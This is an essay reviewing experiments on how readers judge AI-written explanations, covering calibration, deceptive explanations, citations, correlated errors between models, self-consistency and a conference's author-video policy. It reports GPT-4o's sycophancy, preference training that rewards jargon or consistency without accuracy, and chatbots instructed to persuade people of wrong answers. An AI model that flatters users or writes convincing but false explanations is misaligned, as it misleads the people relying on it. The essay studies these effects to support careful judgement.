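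OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the episode, promised to steer training away from sycophancy and to build in more honesty. The company's earlier style guidance, in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, presents formatting as a means to clarity. These documents describe what OpenAI wants from its models but don't show whether the models comply.

### Answers that a computer can check

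Developers can avoid relying on raters' tastes where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. When Wen and colleagues rewarded their models for correct answers, the models got more answers right, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. In the public models that Wang and colleagues examined, the amount of formatting stayed about the same during the final training stage, which rewarded verifiably correct answers.

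Training a model on checked answers can still change how it presents its reasoning. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined a model's internal features after a short period of training that rewarded correct answers. The features that grew stronger mostly concerned mathematical notation and the breaks between reasoning steps, not the content of the problem. Much of the model's improvement came from giving answers in the form the checker required.

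Models have also become accurate enough that it is often reasonable to accept what they say. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), 14 models each answered 70 factual questions, and two other models judged about 96% of the first answers correct. Those verdicts agreed with a manual check of 50.

That paper did not score explanations in the same way, because an explanation has no single label for correctness. The same problem is the main limit on automatic checking. A computer can confirm that a model correctly said an mRNA vaccine cannot give someone the disease, but the model could earn the same reward even if its explanation contained a false step.

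### Jargon and simplicity

In the comparisons that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined, raters chose the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one answer had it. Reward models trained on such data favored jargon much more strongly than people did. On more than half of the pairs that tested for jargon, the models gave the higher score to the answer that most human raters rejected. This suggests that language models trained on those scores would use more jargon, but the researchers did not train any.

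The people in that study were less keen on jargon when nothing else had changed. This fits Cruz and Lombrozo's results, because the rewritten answers replaced plain words with technical ones in explanations that already made sense. Raters might reward jargon more if the explanations had obvious gaps. Extra training examples reduced the reward models' disagreement with people over jargon by about 17 percentage points, so any effect on current chatbots also depends on which corrections their developers have made.

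There is even less evidence on simplicity, meaning naming few causes. None of these studies counted the causes in a model's explanations, and lay preferences vary. People leaned towards a single cause in the experiments with alien diseases but preferred several in answers from Reddit. Researchers could settle the matter fairly easily by asking public models the same "why" questions before and after preference training and counting the causes in each answer.

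## Experiments with machine-written explanations of known accuracy

Researchers can mark a model's answers to exam or trivia questions right or wrong before anyone reads them. By comparing how readers treat the right and wrong answers, they can tell whether an explanation helps readers distinguish the two or only makes them accept more answers. In most of these experiments, machine-written explanations have made readers more willing to accept answers without making them much better at spotting errors, although one recent study found a clear improvement. Researchers usually mark only the answer, not each step of the explanation.

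### Readers' confidence and the model's

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence. Its two main experiments had 301 participants and used GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, which newer models have since superseded.

A language model assigns a probability to each token that could come next. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers took the probabilities of the letters A to D and scaled them to add up to 1. For example, if a model gives C a probability of 0.4 and the other three letters a combined 0.4, its confidence in C is 0.4/0.8, or 50%. For trivia questions, GPT-4o gave a short answer and then judged whether that answer was true or false. Its confidence was the probability of "true", scaled in the same way.

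Readers did not see these figures. They saw the question and the model's explanation of its answer, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. The researchers then calculated two measures for both the readers and the model:

- Calibration error is the average difference between confidence and accuracy. If readers are 90% confident in a group of answers and 60% of them are right, the error for that group is 0.30.
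- Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

The last column of the table comes from the second experiment, in which the wording of the explanations varied.

| | Model | Readers, default explanations | Readers, wording matched to model confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Calibration error** | | | |
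| GPT-3.5 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| **Discrimination** | | | |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

With the default explanations, readers did only slightly better than guessing. The models' internal probabilities contained much more information about which answers were right, but the text conveyed little of it.

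The calibration results are less clear. For GPT-4o, readers were only slightly worse calibrated than the model. The researchers also chose questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, so they included many that were hard for the models. GPT-4o was right on 63% of the trivia questions in the experiment, compared with 85% of the 5,000 from which they came. A reader who expected it to be right 85% of the time would have been 22 points too confident here, though 85% is a fair estimate of its usual accuracy on such questions.

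Readers of the multiple-choice explanations also gave their own answers and agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were not clearly better at judging the model's answers on it.

### Length and expressed uncertainty

In the second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models write nine versions of each explanation, combining three levels of stated confidence ("not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure") with three lengths. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. The shortest versions contained no reasons, only a sentence such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]."

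Readers were more confident in an answer when the wording was more certain and when the explanation was longer. The extra length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their score on this ability, called discrimination, was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with single-sentence ones, and the data were about four times as likely if length made no difference to discrimination as if it did.

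The researchers balanced the nine versions across questions, so neither length nor wording was related to accuracy. The experiment shows that readers respond to length, but it doesn't show whether longer chatbot answers are more often right in practice. The wording also affected the content. When GPT-3.5 was asked to explain why it was unsure of a correct answer about two colliding carts, it invented a reason for doubt and then endorsed a wrong answer. Readers of the uncertain versions may therefore have been reacting to bad reasoning as well as to "I am not sure".

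The researchers estimated the effect of matching wording to the model's confidence by keeping only the ratings where the two already matched. For example, they kept a rating of a "not sure" explanation only if the model's confidence was low. Discrimination rose to between 0.65 and 0.69, and calibration error fell. They had chosen the boundaries between low, medium and high confidence that gave the best results on the same data, which exaggerates the improvement. But discrimination for GPT-3.5 still averaged 0.65 across all the boundaries they tried, compared with 0.59 for the default explanations. A further experiment with 81 people and less formulaic wording gave similar results.

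Matched wording did not help readers choose better answers, because knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't reveal the right one. Such wording could still help a patient decide whether to ask a doctor.

Expressed uncertainty therefore helps readers judge accuracy only if it reflects the model's confidence and that confidence tracks accuracy. In roughly a quarter of the pairs, the models' confidence was higher for the wrong answer. Preference training may also make expressed uncertainty a less reliable cue, since reward models tend to penalise expressions of doubt.

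### Honest and deceptive explanations of headlines

In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) studied explanations that argue for a wrong verdict. They had GPT-3 complete the sentences "This is true because…" and "This is false because…" for true and false news headlines, so that each headline had an honest and a deceptive explanation. They selected the explanations from several attempts, partly for relevance.

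Each of 589 Americans rated 20 headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, they saw an AI system's verdict, with or without an explanation, and could change their rating. The table shows their average belief afterwards, calculated from the paper's regression coefficients.

| | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdict alone | 1.68 | 3.62 |
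| Right verdict with honest explanation | 1.61 | 3.77 |
| Wrong verdict alone | 2.39 | 2.61 |
| Wrong verdict with deceptive explanation | 2.64 | 2.36 |

The verdict had a much larger effect than the explanation. A deceptive explanation moved belief a further 0.25 points in the wrong direction for both kinds of headline. This shift was enough to make people believe false headlines slightly more than true ones. (The paper's figures of 0.32 and −0.72 are interaction terms, which have to be added to other coefficients to give the full effect.) Honest explanations moved belief in the right direction, but by less.

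Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. The limits of the rating scale could explain this difference even if the deceptive explanations were no better written or more convincing. Someone who already rates a true headline 4 can move up only one point after an honest explanation, but down three after a deceptive one. In a parallel experiment with 610 people, which used trivia statements, explanations did not add significantly to the effect of the verdict.

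Some of the explanations were logically invalid, meaning that the verdict would not follow even if the explanation were true. An invented example is the headline "The bridge collapsed" with the explanation "This is true because the bridge is old." When a deceptive explanation of a false headline was invalid, people believed the headline less than when the explanation was valid, and about as much as when they saw the wrong verdict alone. Readers evidently noticed some of the bad logic. But when a deceptive explanation called a true headline false, its validity made no significant difference, and even invalid explanations led people to doubt the headline.

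People who did better on three reasoning puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem were not significantly less affected by deceptive explanations. Three puzzles are a crude measure of reasoning skill, so this doesn't rule out a modest benefit. People who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about a false headline believed it more after a deceptive explanation. However, they gave that rating after seeing the AI's feedback, so the explanation itself may have made them feel knowledgeable.

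### Newer experiments, and one clear benefit

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high-school graduates hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, with answers from the model DeepSeek R1, half of which were wrong. People who saw only the answer accepted 60% of the right answers and 54% of the wrong ones. With an explanation supporting the answer, the rates were 74% and 58%. With the model's reasoning trace, the text it produced before answering, they were 75% and 54%.

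Palod and colleagues conclude that these explanations persuade people without informing them, but their figures don't quite fit that conclusion. The gap between how often people accepted right and wrong answers grew from 6 points to 16 with the explanation and 21 with the trace. Arguments for and against the answer widened it as much. Each group had only 25 people, who judged eight answers each, so all of these improvements could be due to chance.

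More worryingly, their participants judged answers correctly less often when they found the reasoning trace helpful (56%) than when they found it unhelpful (67%). They accepted 87% of answers when they found the trace helpful, compared with 36% when they found it unhelpful. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) similarly found that the more people trusted a model's flawed reasoning, the fewer of its errors they detected.

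A larger experiment found no overall benefit from explanations. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had 320 people predict whether a student would pass a course or whether an adult earned above a certain amount. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, and most also saw an explanation. People who saw explanations followed the predictions more often but were no more accurate, apparently because they followed more of the wrong predictions as well as more of the right ones. Explanations had little chance to help in this task because readers could already see the facts about each person, and because a sensible argument can still lead to a wrong prediction, as when a studious student fails.

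The clearest benefit comes from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* by Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026). They gave 80 university students logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, along with ChatGPT-5's answers. They chose the questions so that 60% of those answers were right.

| | Chose the right answer when the AI was right | Chose the right answer when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
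|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer alone | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| With an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| With the AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Students given the AI's explanations did better than the AI itself, which was right 60% of the time. The explanations helped them both accept right answers and correct wrong ones. Each group had only 20 students, but the gain in accuracy was large and statistically significant. Showing the AI's confidence as percentages did not help (47.0% accuracy), probably because its confidence was often very high when it was wrong.

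In another of their experiments, 27 students solved visual puzzles in three stages. Seeing an AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37% to 50%. Also seeing an explanation, either in words or as a heatmap, left accuracy at 49% but made the students more confident.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that explanations in words suit verbal questions better than visual ones. Another likely reason is that an LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so readers can check each step of an explanation against the text, which readers of trivia answers or a leaflet about mRNA mostly cannot do. But the experiments also used different models, which may explain part of the difference.

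Where people can check an answer, they may also check it less carefully if it comes with an explanation. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), machine-written explanations helped people verify AI answers about documents faster but made them worse at detecting wrong answers. Passages from the documents did not make them worse at this. Explanations can also mislead AI models that judge other models' answers. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) found that plausible explanations made these models accept more right and more wrong answers, with no clear change on average in how well they told right answers from wrong ones.

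### Learning whether to trust a model

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether readers learn from experience how far to trust a model. Students had five short conversations with a chatbot about science and logic questions. In the first four, the chatbot was either always right, right half the time or always wrong. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student.

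When students learned the correct answer after each conversation, the chatbot's fifth conversation persuaded 95% of those for whom it had always been right and 61% of those for whom it had always been wrong. In a second experiment, students did not learn the correct answers, and the chatbot persuaded 90% and 89% of these groups. A third experiment randomly assigned 420 students to learn the answers or not, and confirmed that students adjusted to the chatbot's record only when they learned the answers.

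Students' prior knowledge helped them somewhat. In their first conversation, about a question they had answered confidently, the chatbot changed their minds 84% of the time when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. On the questions they were least sure about, it was no more persuasive when it was right than when it was wrong. These chatbots had instructions to argue for a given answer as persuasively as possible, so their errors may have been more convincing than ordinary mistakes.

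### What changes when models are rarely wrong

Most of these experiments used answers that were wrong 40% to 50% of the time. Current models make far fewer errors on ordinary factual questions. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, for instance, about 96% of first answers were correct. Researchers have a good reason to include more errors. Palod and colleagues point out that people who trust every answer from a nearly perfect model will usually be right, so every kind of explanation will seem to work.

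Suppose one reader accepts everything, while a more careful reader accepts 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. The table shows how many of each reader's 100 judgments are correct.

| | 50 answers wrong | 5 answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 50 | 95 |
| Accepts 80% of right and 40% of wrong answers | 70 | 79 |

When half the answers are wrong, the careful reader does much better. When only five are wrong, she catches three of them but rejects 19 right answers, so on average she would make fewer mistakes by accepting everything. Her caution then helps only if accepting a wrong answer is more than about six times as bad as rejecting a right one (19/3). That may well be true of advice about a drug dose, but not of most trivia.

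For the same reason, an explanation that raises acceptance looks more useful as models improve. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, explanations in favour of the answer raised the share of correct judgments from 53% to 58%. If only 5% of the answers were wrong, and readers accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the experiment, the share would rise from 60% to 72%. Readers would still accept slightly more of the wrong answers with an explanation than without one.

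The few remaining errors are also harder to spot. Suppose a reader notices an odd step in 40% of wrong explanations and 10% of right ones. If 500 of 1,000 explanations are wrong, she notices odd steps in 200 wrong explanations and 50 right ones, so 80% of the explanations with odd steps are wrong. If only 50 are wrong, she notices odd steps in 20 wrong explanations and 95 right ones, so only 17% of the explanations with odd steps are wrong. She would soon learn to ignore odd steps, even though they are still four times as common in wrong explanations as in right ones. Odd steps may also become a weaker sign of error if better models stop making the mistakes that readers notice most easily.

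Readers also get less practice with wrong answers. Students in Jones and colleagues' first experiment became more sceptical after up to four wrong answers in a row, each of which the researchers pointed out. Someone who asks five questions of a model that is wrong 5% of the time has a 77% chance (0.95⁵) of getting no wrong answers, and may not find out if they do get one.

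## Tests of which cues separate right explanations from wrong ones

A cue can stop being useful once writers, or the companies that train language models, have a reason to add it to every explanation. The cues that stay useful are harder to produce for a wrong explanation than for a right one. In experiments, relevant sources and visible contradictions made people less likely to accept wrong answers, while asking a model more questions helped less than one might expect.

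### What a cue costs to produce

Suppose being believed is worth £100 to the writer of a leaflet, and glossy paper costs £20. Writers of good and bad leaflets will both pay for it, so it has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't help readers tell the leaflets apart. Paper that cost £200 wouldn't help either, because nobody would use it. But if a feature cost £20 to add to a good leaflet and £200 to add to a bad one, only good leaflets would have it. This difference in cost makes the cue informative. If a tool cut both costs to £1, writers of good and bad leaflets would both add the feature, and it would no longer help readers.

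Language models make it easier to write fluent explanations without knowing the subject. A clear account of how a vaccine works used to take some knowledge and a good deal of time to write, but a model can now produce one as easily for a false claim as for a true one. Jargon has always been easy to add, although it impresses people less once they have to look for a missing step in the explanation. "I'm not sure" is also easy to add or leave out, so it helps only if it reflects how likely the model is to be right.

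Other cues are partly easy and partly hard to fake. Anyone can add a citation, but it is harder to find a reputable source that supports a false claim. A short false explanation can easily be consistent, but a longer one has more chances to contradict itself or something the reader knows. An unexpected question may stump someone who has memorised an explanation, but a language model can always produce a reply, so the reader learns something only by checking whether its replies agree with each other and with the facts.

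This reasoning applies to cues that someone has a reason to fake. Bower and colleagues studied picture descriptions whose writers had nothing to gain by bluffing, and there specific details were a good sign of knowledge. But a cue can also become useless without anyone intending to deceive, because preference training teaches models to produce whatever raters reward.

### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

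The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. He listed five kinds of evidence:

- the arguments the experts give for their own views and against each other's
- agreement from other experts
- other experts' assessments of the two, including formal credentials
- signs of interests or biases
- the experts' track records

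Novices usually can't check the technical claims in an argument, but they can watch how the argument goes. If one expert answers every objection and the other never does, the novice has some reason to think that the first knows more. Quick, smooth replies are weaker evidence, since skilled debaters, well-coached witnesses and fluent chatbots can produce them without knowing more. Goldman cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer, who warns that demeanour is least trustworthy where people pay well for it, as in court.

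Interests are often easier for a novice to find out about. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs that found that 38% of studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. A favourable report from a company is therefore weak evidence, but an unfavourable one probably deserves extra weight because the company had no reason to want it.

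Agreement among experts is less useful than it looks if they are not independent. Suppose expert A accepts a claim, and the novice then learns that expert B accepts it too. The likelihood ratio for B's opinion is:

P(B accepts the claim | A accepts it and it is true) / P(B accepts the claim | A accepts it and it is false)

If B blindly follows A, both probabilities are 1, so the ratio is 1 and B adds nothing. The ratio is also 1 if B follows A only 40% of the time, whether A is right or wrong.

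Suppose A and B each accept 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones, and the odds that a claim is true start at 1 to 1. If A accepts the claim, the odds rise to 9 to 1. If B judges independently and also accepts it, they rise to 81 to 1. But if B accepts 95% of the true claims that A accepts and 80% of the false claims that A accepts, B's acceptance multiplies the odds by only 95/80, to about 11 to 1.

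In *When experts disagree*, Coady replies that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions is not true in general. One reason to doubt it is that followers may have chosen their leader well. A doctor who always follows one textbook adds some support to that book if she picked it after seeing others fail. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* agrees that novices have little hope of settling the disputed issue themselves, but proposes giving up the problem Goldman set.

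### When several models agree

A reader can easily ask two or three chatbots the same question, but their answers are far from independent. Companies train chatbots on similar data, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tended to make more similar mistakes. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known link, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

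*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while earlier research found 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable, because two sensible forecasters who independently give an event a 30% chance make the same error if it happens. The 0.77 figure therefore probably overstates how far the models share misconceptions.

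*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) measured shared mistakes more directly. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the vote could not identify which one.

Agreement between models still has some value. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families all gave the same wrong answer on only 6 of 198 graduate-level science questions and on none of 530 mathematics problems. In one case, all four gave an amount of energy per mole, as is conventional, when the expected answer was per gram. Readers also seldom know in advance which model is best on a subject, so a vote may still be better than picking one at random.

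*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) studied models that judge other models' answers. It found that mixing leading commercial models with ones whose weights anyone can download gave the most independent information. Readers who consult two chatbots probably learn most when the answers differ, since at least one must then be wrong or incomplete.

### Sources and contradictions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested several cues in one experiment. They gave 308 Americans eight yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, with answers from an invented AI system called Theta. Each answer was right or wrong, came with or without an explanation, and came with or without three links to sources. Each participant saw all eight combinations once.

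The last column of the table averages people's accuracy over right and wrong AI answers.

| | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations raised people's agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, so they helped people tell the two apart. Adding an explanation to the sources removed most of the drop in agreement with wrong answers.

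The low accuracy comes largely from the choice of questions. The researchers used only questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study answered correctly, so the wrong answers tended to seem more plausible than the right ones. People who saw only the AI's answer did worse than chance. Explanations raised agreement more for right answers than for wrong ones, but agreement with wrong answers started higher, so it had less room to rise.

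Explanations also made people less likely to ask follow-up questions. When a wrong answer came alone, 65% of people wrote one, compared with 28% when the answer came with an explanation. This is some of the better evidence for Nguyen's worry that a feeling of clarity leads people to stop inquiring too soon, although people knew they would not get a reply.

The sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate, but 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. When the AI was wrong, people who clicked on a source got only 37% of the questions right, compared with 24% for people who had sources but did not click and about 20% for people without sources. Participants chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful to begin with.

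Contradictions also kept some people from agreeing with wrong answers. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and none of the 12 for right answers did. One claimed that Brazil had more than two thirds of South America's population, then gave figures of about 213 million out of 430 million, which is roughly half. People agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers that came with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones.

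Kim and colleagues did not create the contradictions, so something else about those three questions may have made people doubtful. They also did not measure who noticed the contradictions, and nearly 70% agreement suggests that many people did not. In this small set, every explanation that contradicted itself was wrong. Consistency was only weak evidence of a right answer, because all 12 right explanations and 9 of the 12 wrong ones were consistent, a likelihood ratio of 12/9, or about 1.3. Training on human approval may weaken the cue further, since the models that Wen and colleagues trained this way contradicted themselves less often after training but were not right more often.

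### Citations that nobody opens

Sources helped in that experiment partly because they were relevant. Ding, Facciani and colleagues' *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) includes a test of irrelevant sources. The researchers invited 303 people to ask a chatbot ten questions of their choice and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some people saw no citations, and others saw one or five. Some of those who saw citations got irrelevant links taken from other participants' questions.

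Average trust was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five could easily be due to chance. After adjusting for age, education and similar factors, Ding and colleagues estimated that a citation added 0.39 points, less 0.27 if it was irrelevant.

The paper's summary reports that citations increased trust even when they were random. But the two estimates imply that trust was only about 0.13 points higher with irrelevant citations than with none. By a rough calculation, that difference is too small to distinguish from zero, especially since the analysis treated about 3,000 ratings from 303 people as independent. The safer conclusion is that relevant citations raised trust somewhat and irrelevant ones may have raised it slightly.

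People checked citations for fewer than 10% of the answers that had them, even though the researchers counted merely holding the cursor over a citation to see its web address as checking. More people checked when answers had five citations (59 of 101) than when they had one (24 of 96), perhaps because there were more citations to hover over.

Answers with irrelevant citations that people had checked averaged 7.55, about the same as answers with no citations. Checking may have removed any benefit of the irrelevant citation, but people may also have checked because they already doubted the answer. Seeing an irrelevant link did not clearly make them trust the chatbot's later answers less. Perhaps they blamed the link and not the chatbot, or did not realise that the link was irrelevant.

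The experiment did not record whether the answers were true, so it cannot show whether citations helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Together with the results from Kim and colleagues, it suggests that a citation is useful mainly for what readers find when they open it. Citations are easy to fake, but including one still seems to increase trust a little.

### Arguments for and against an answer

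Goldman describes a novice watching two experts argue. Palod and colleagues tried something similar with a single model, using it to generate arguments both for and against an answer. If the answer is wrong, one of the objections may identify the mistake, which makes the answer harder to defend. But the same model wrote both sides, so the mistake could go unmentioned in both.

Two-sided arguments were one of five conditions in their experiment with hard science and mathematics problems. "False trust" in the table is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. (Other figures in the paper imply acceptance rates that differ from these by up to about 1.5 points.)

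| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 47.3% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% |
| Summary of reasoning trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 43.6% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 41.9% |

According to the paper's abstract, two-sided arguments are the only format that helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. But false trust was highest when people saw no explanation. Palod and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote and suggest that people knew too little to judge an answer without an explanation. But if so, the other conditions must have given them something useful.

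Full traces also led to the same accuracy as two-sided arguments. The two differed mainly in acceptance bias, with two-sided arguments making people more cautious. With either summaries or two-sided arguments, people accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than with the answer alone. Among people who said they didn't know how to solve a problem, the group most like lay readers, full traces led to slightly higher accuracy and slightly less false trust than two-sided arguments.

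Each group of 25 people judged 100 wrong answers in total. The 7-point difference in acceptance between people who saw only the answer and those who saw two-sided arguments therefore has a margin of error of about 14 points. The study would have needed about 200 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a difference of that size.

People judged 64% of answers correctly when they found two-sided arguments helpful and 51% when they did not, whereas those who found a reasoning trace helpful did worse than those who didn't. If a larger experiment confirms this, feeling that an explanation helped may be a better guide when the explanation includes objections.

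### Asking again and asking more

Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer three questions each. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong 13 times, and people accepted it in 9 of those cases. The participants then tried the same questions again with suggested prompts, such as asking ChatGPT to explain why it might be wrong. They gave the same final answer in 44 of 47 cases and went from wrong to right in the other three. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8.

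More questioning therefore made people surer much more often than it made them right. But they had already committed to an answer and may have been reluctant to change it. Some follow-up questions clearly helped. One person noticed that ChatGPT had given two different years for Tesla's first car, asked three more questions and reached the right answer. Another checked sources and found that ChatGPT had assumed the wrong size for a Go board. In 7 of the 11 cases where people overcame a wrong answer from ChatGPT, they had checked sources.

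Some participants became more confident because ChatGPT kept giving the same answer. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Kaihua Ding (2026) tested how well this repetition indicates that an answer is correct. Fifty-three graduate students wrote their own prompts and asked a model each question 50 times. The questions included GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options.

The correlation between how consistently a model answered and whether its most common answer was right ranged from 0.20 to 0.59. Consistency was least useful for GPT-4.1, the largest OpenAI model tested. When it gave the same answer to a GPQA question at least 80% of the time, that answer was wrong in 48% of cases, barely below its overall error rate of 52%. Consistency was more useful for a smaller model that reasoned step by step, which was wrong in 28% of cases when it was consistent and 42% overall.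 These models are old, so the error rates are out of date, but the reason for the problem is more general.

Asking a model the same question again repeats the same process. If a model has a 70% chance of giving a particular wrong answer each time, and someone asks it 11 times, there is about a 92% chance that most of its answers will be that wrong one. The repetition then makes the mistake look more certain. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) notes that on hard questions, the majority answer can even be less accurate than a single answer.

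Rewording a question doesn't reliably expose a wrong answer. On 28% of the GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 was consistently wrong for every student who asked, although each wrote a different prompt. Usually only two or three students asked the same question, so more wordings might have exposed more of the errors. A changed answer is more informative than a repeated one because it shows that at least one of the answers was wrong.

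### Checking a prediction

Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence, but judging them seems to require knowledge that a novice lacks. He answers that some claims become easy to check later. Few people in 2001 could work out whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. Someone who repeatedly gets such predictions right must know something that other people don't.

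A correct prediction is a good cue that an explanation is right, because wrong explanations seldom make correct predictions except by luck. For example, the false idea that ships float because iron is lighter than water predicts that an iron nail will float, which anyone can disprove with a glass of water. But a prediction is a useful cue only if rival explanations don't make it too. A leaflet that predicts a sore arm after a vaccination will be right even if its explanation of mRNA is wrong, since most injections make the arm sore.

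A prediction also has to come before the result. For one analysis, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* excluded 154 of its 568 forecasting questions because the models might have learned the outcomes in training. A model that has learned an outcome can "predict" it without understanding the event.

Finally, readers have to find out whether an explanation was right. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, a chatbot's record affected how much students believed it only when the students learned the right answers. People rarely get such feedback on explanations. They can test an explanation of why the leaves in their garden turned yellow by trying the suggested remedy and seeing whether it works, but they have no similar test for an explanation of why the Roman Empire fell.

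### A conference that asks authors to explain their papers

Academic reviewers now face much the same problem as lay readers. In their note on Kretschmer's *On AI Disclosures* (2026), an essay about mathematical research, the editors observe that AI has made papers easy to produce, while refereeing them still takes a lot of work. Kretschmer wants journals to require detailed statements of how authors used AI. Such statements may encourage honest authors to be open, but authors can write a false statement as easily as a true one.

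STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has chosen a cue that should be harder to fake. For its 2027 meeting, authors must submit a 20 to 30 minute video in which at least one of them appears and explains the work. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that people can now use AI tools to produce papers on important open problems without understanding the problem or the field, and that such people would probably be unable to explain the result well or answer questions about it.

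Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, authors may use AI to prepare their slides but not to give the talk. Reviewers should ignore production quality. They don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits. STOC treats a paper with no video as withdrawn.

Explaining a proof for 25 minutes is much easier for someone who understands it, so the talk is a useful cue, but the speaker doesn't have to answer questions. STOC's *Call for Papers* made the video due one to two weeks after the paper, which gives authors time to have a model explain the proof to them or write them a script to rehearse. An author who does this may come to understand the proof, which would serve the conference's purpose, or may only learn to recite it. A short live interview with unexpected questions would distinguish these cases better but take more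 of the reviewers' time.

Time is already scarce. The conference received about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years, and its public list for 2027 has 1,665 papers. Watching a 25-minute video for each paper would take almost 700 hours, or about seven hours per person if the 99 committee members split the videos evenly.

The video also tests the author's understanding rather than the proof. An AI-written proof can be correct even if the author cannot explain it, and a nervous speaker may explain a proof poorly despite understanding it. The committee still judges correctness from the written paper, which must contain every proof. STOC calls its new policies experiments, and authors will not learn its decisions until February 2027. The committee could then test the cue by comparing how well authors explained their papers with how many errors reviewers found in them.
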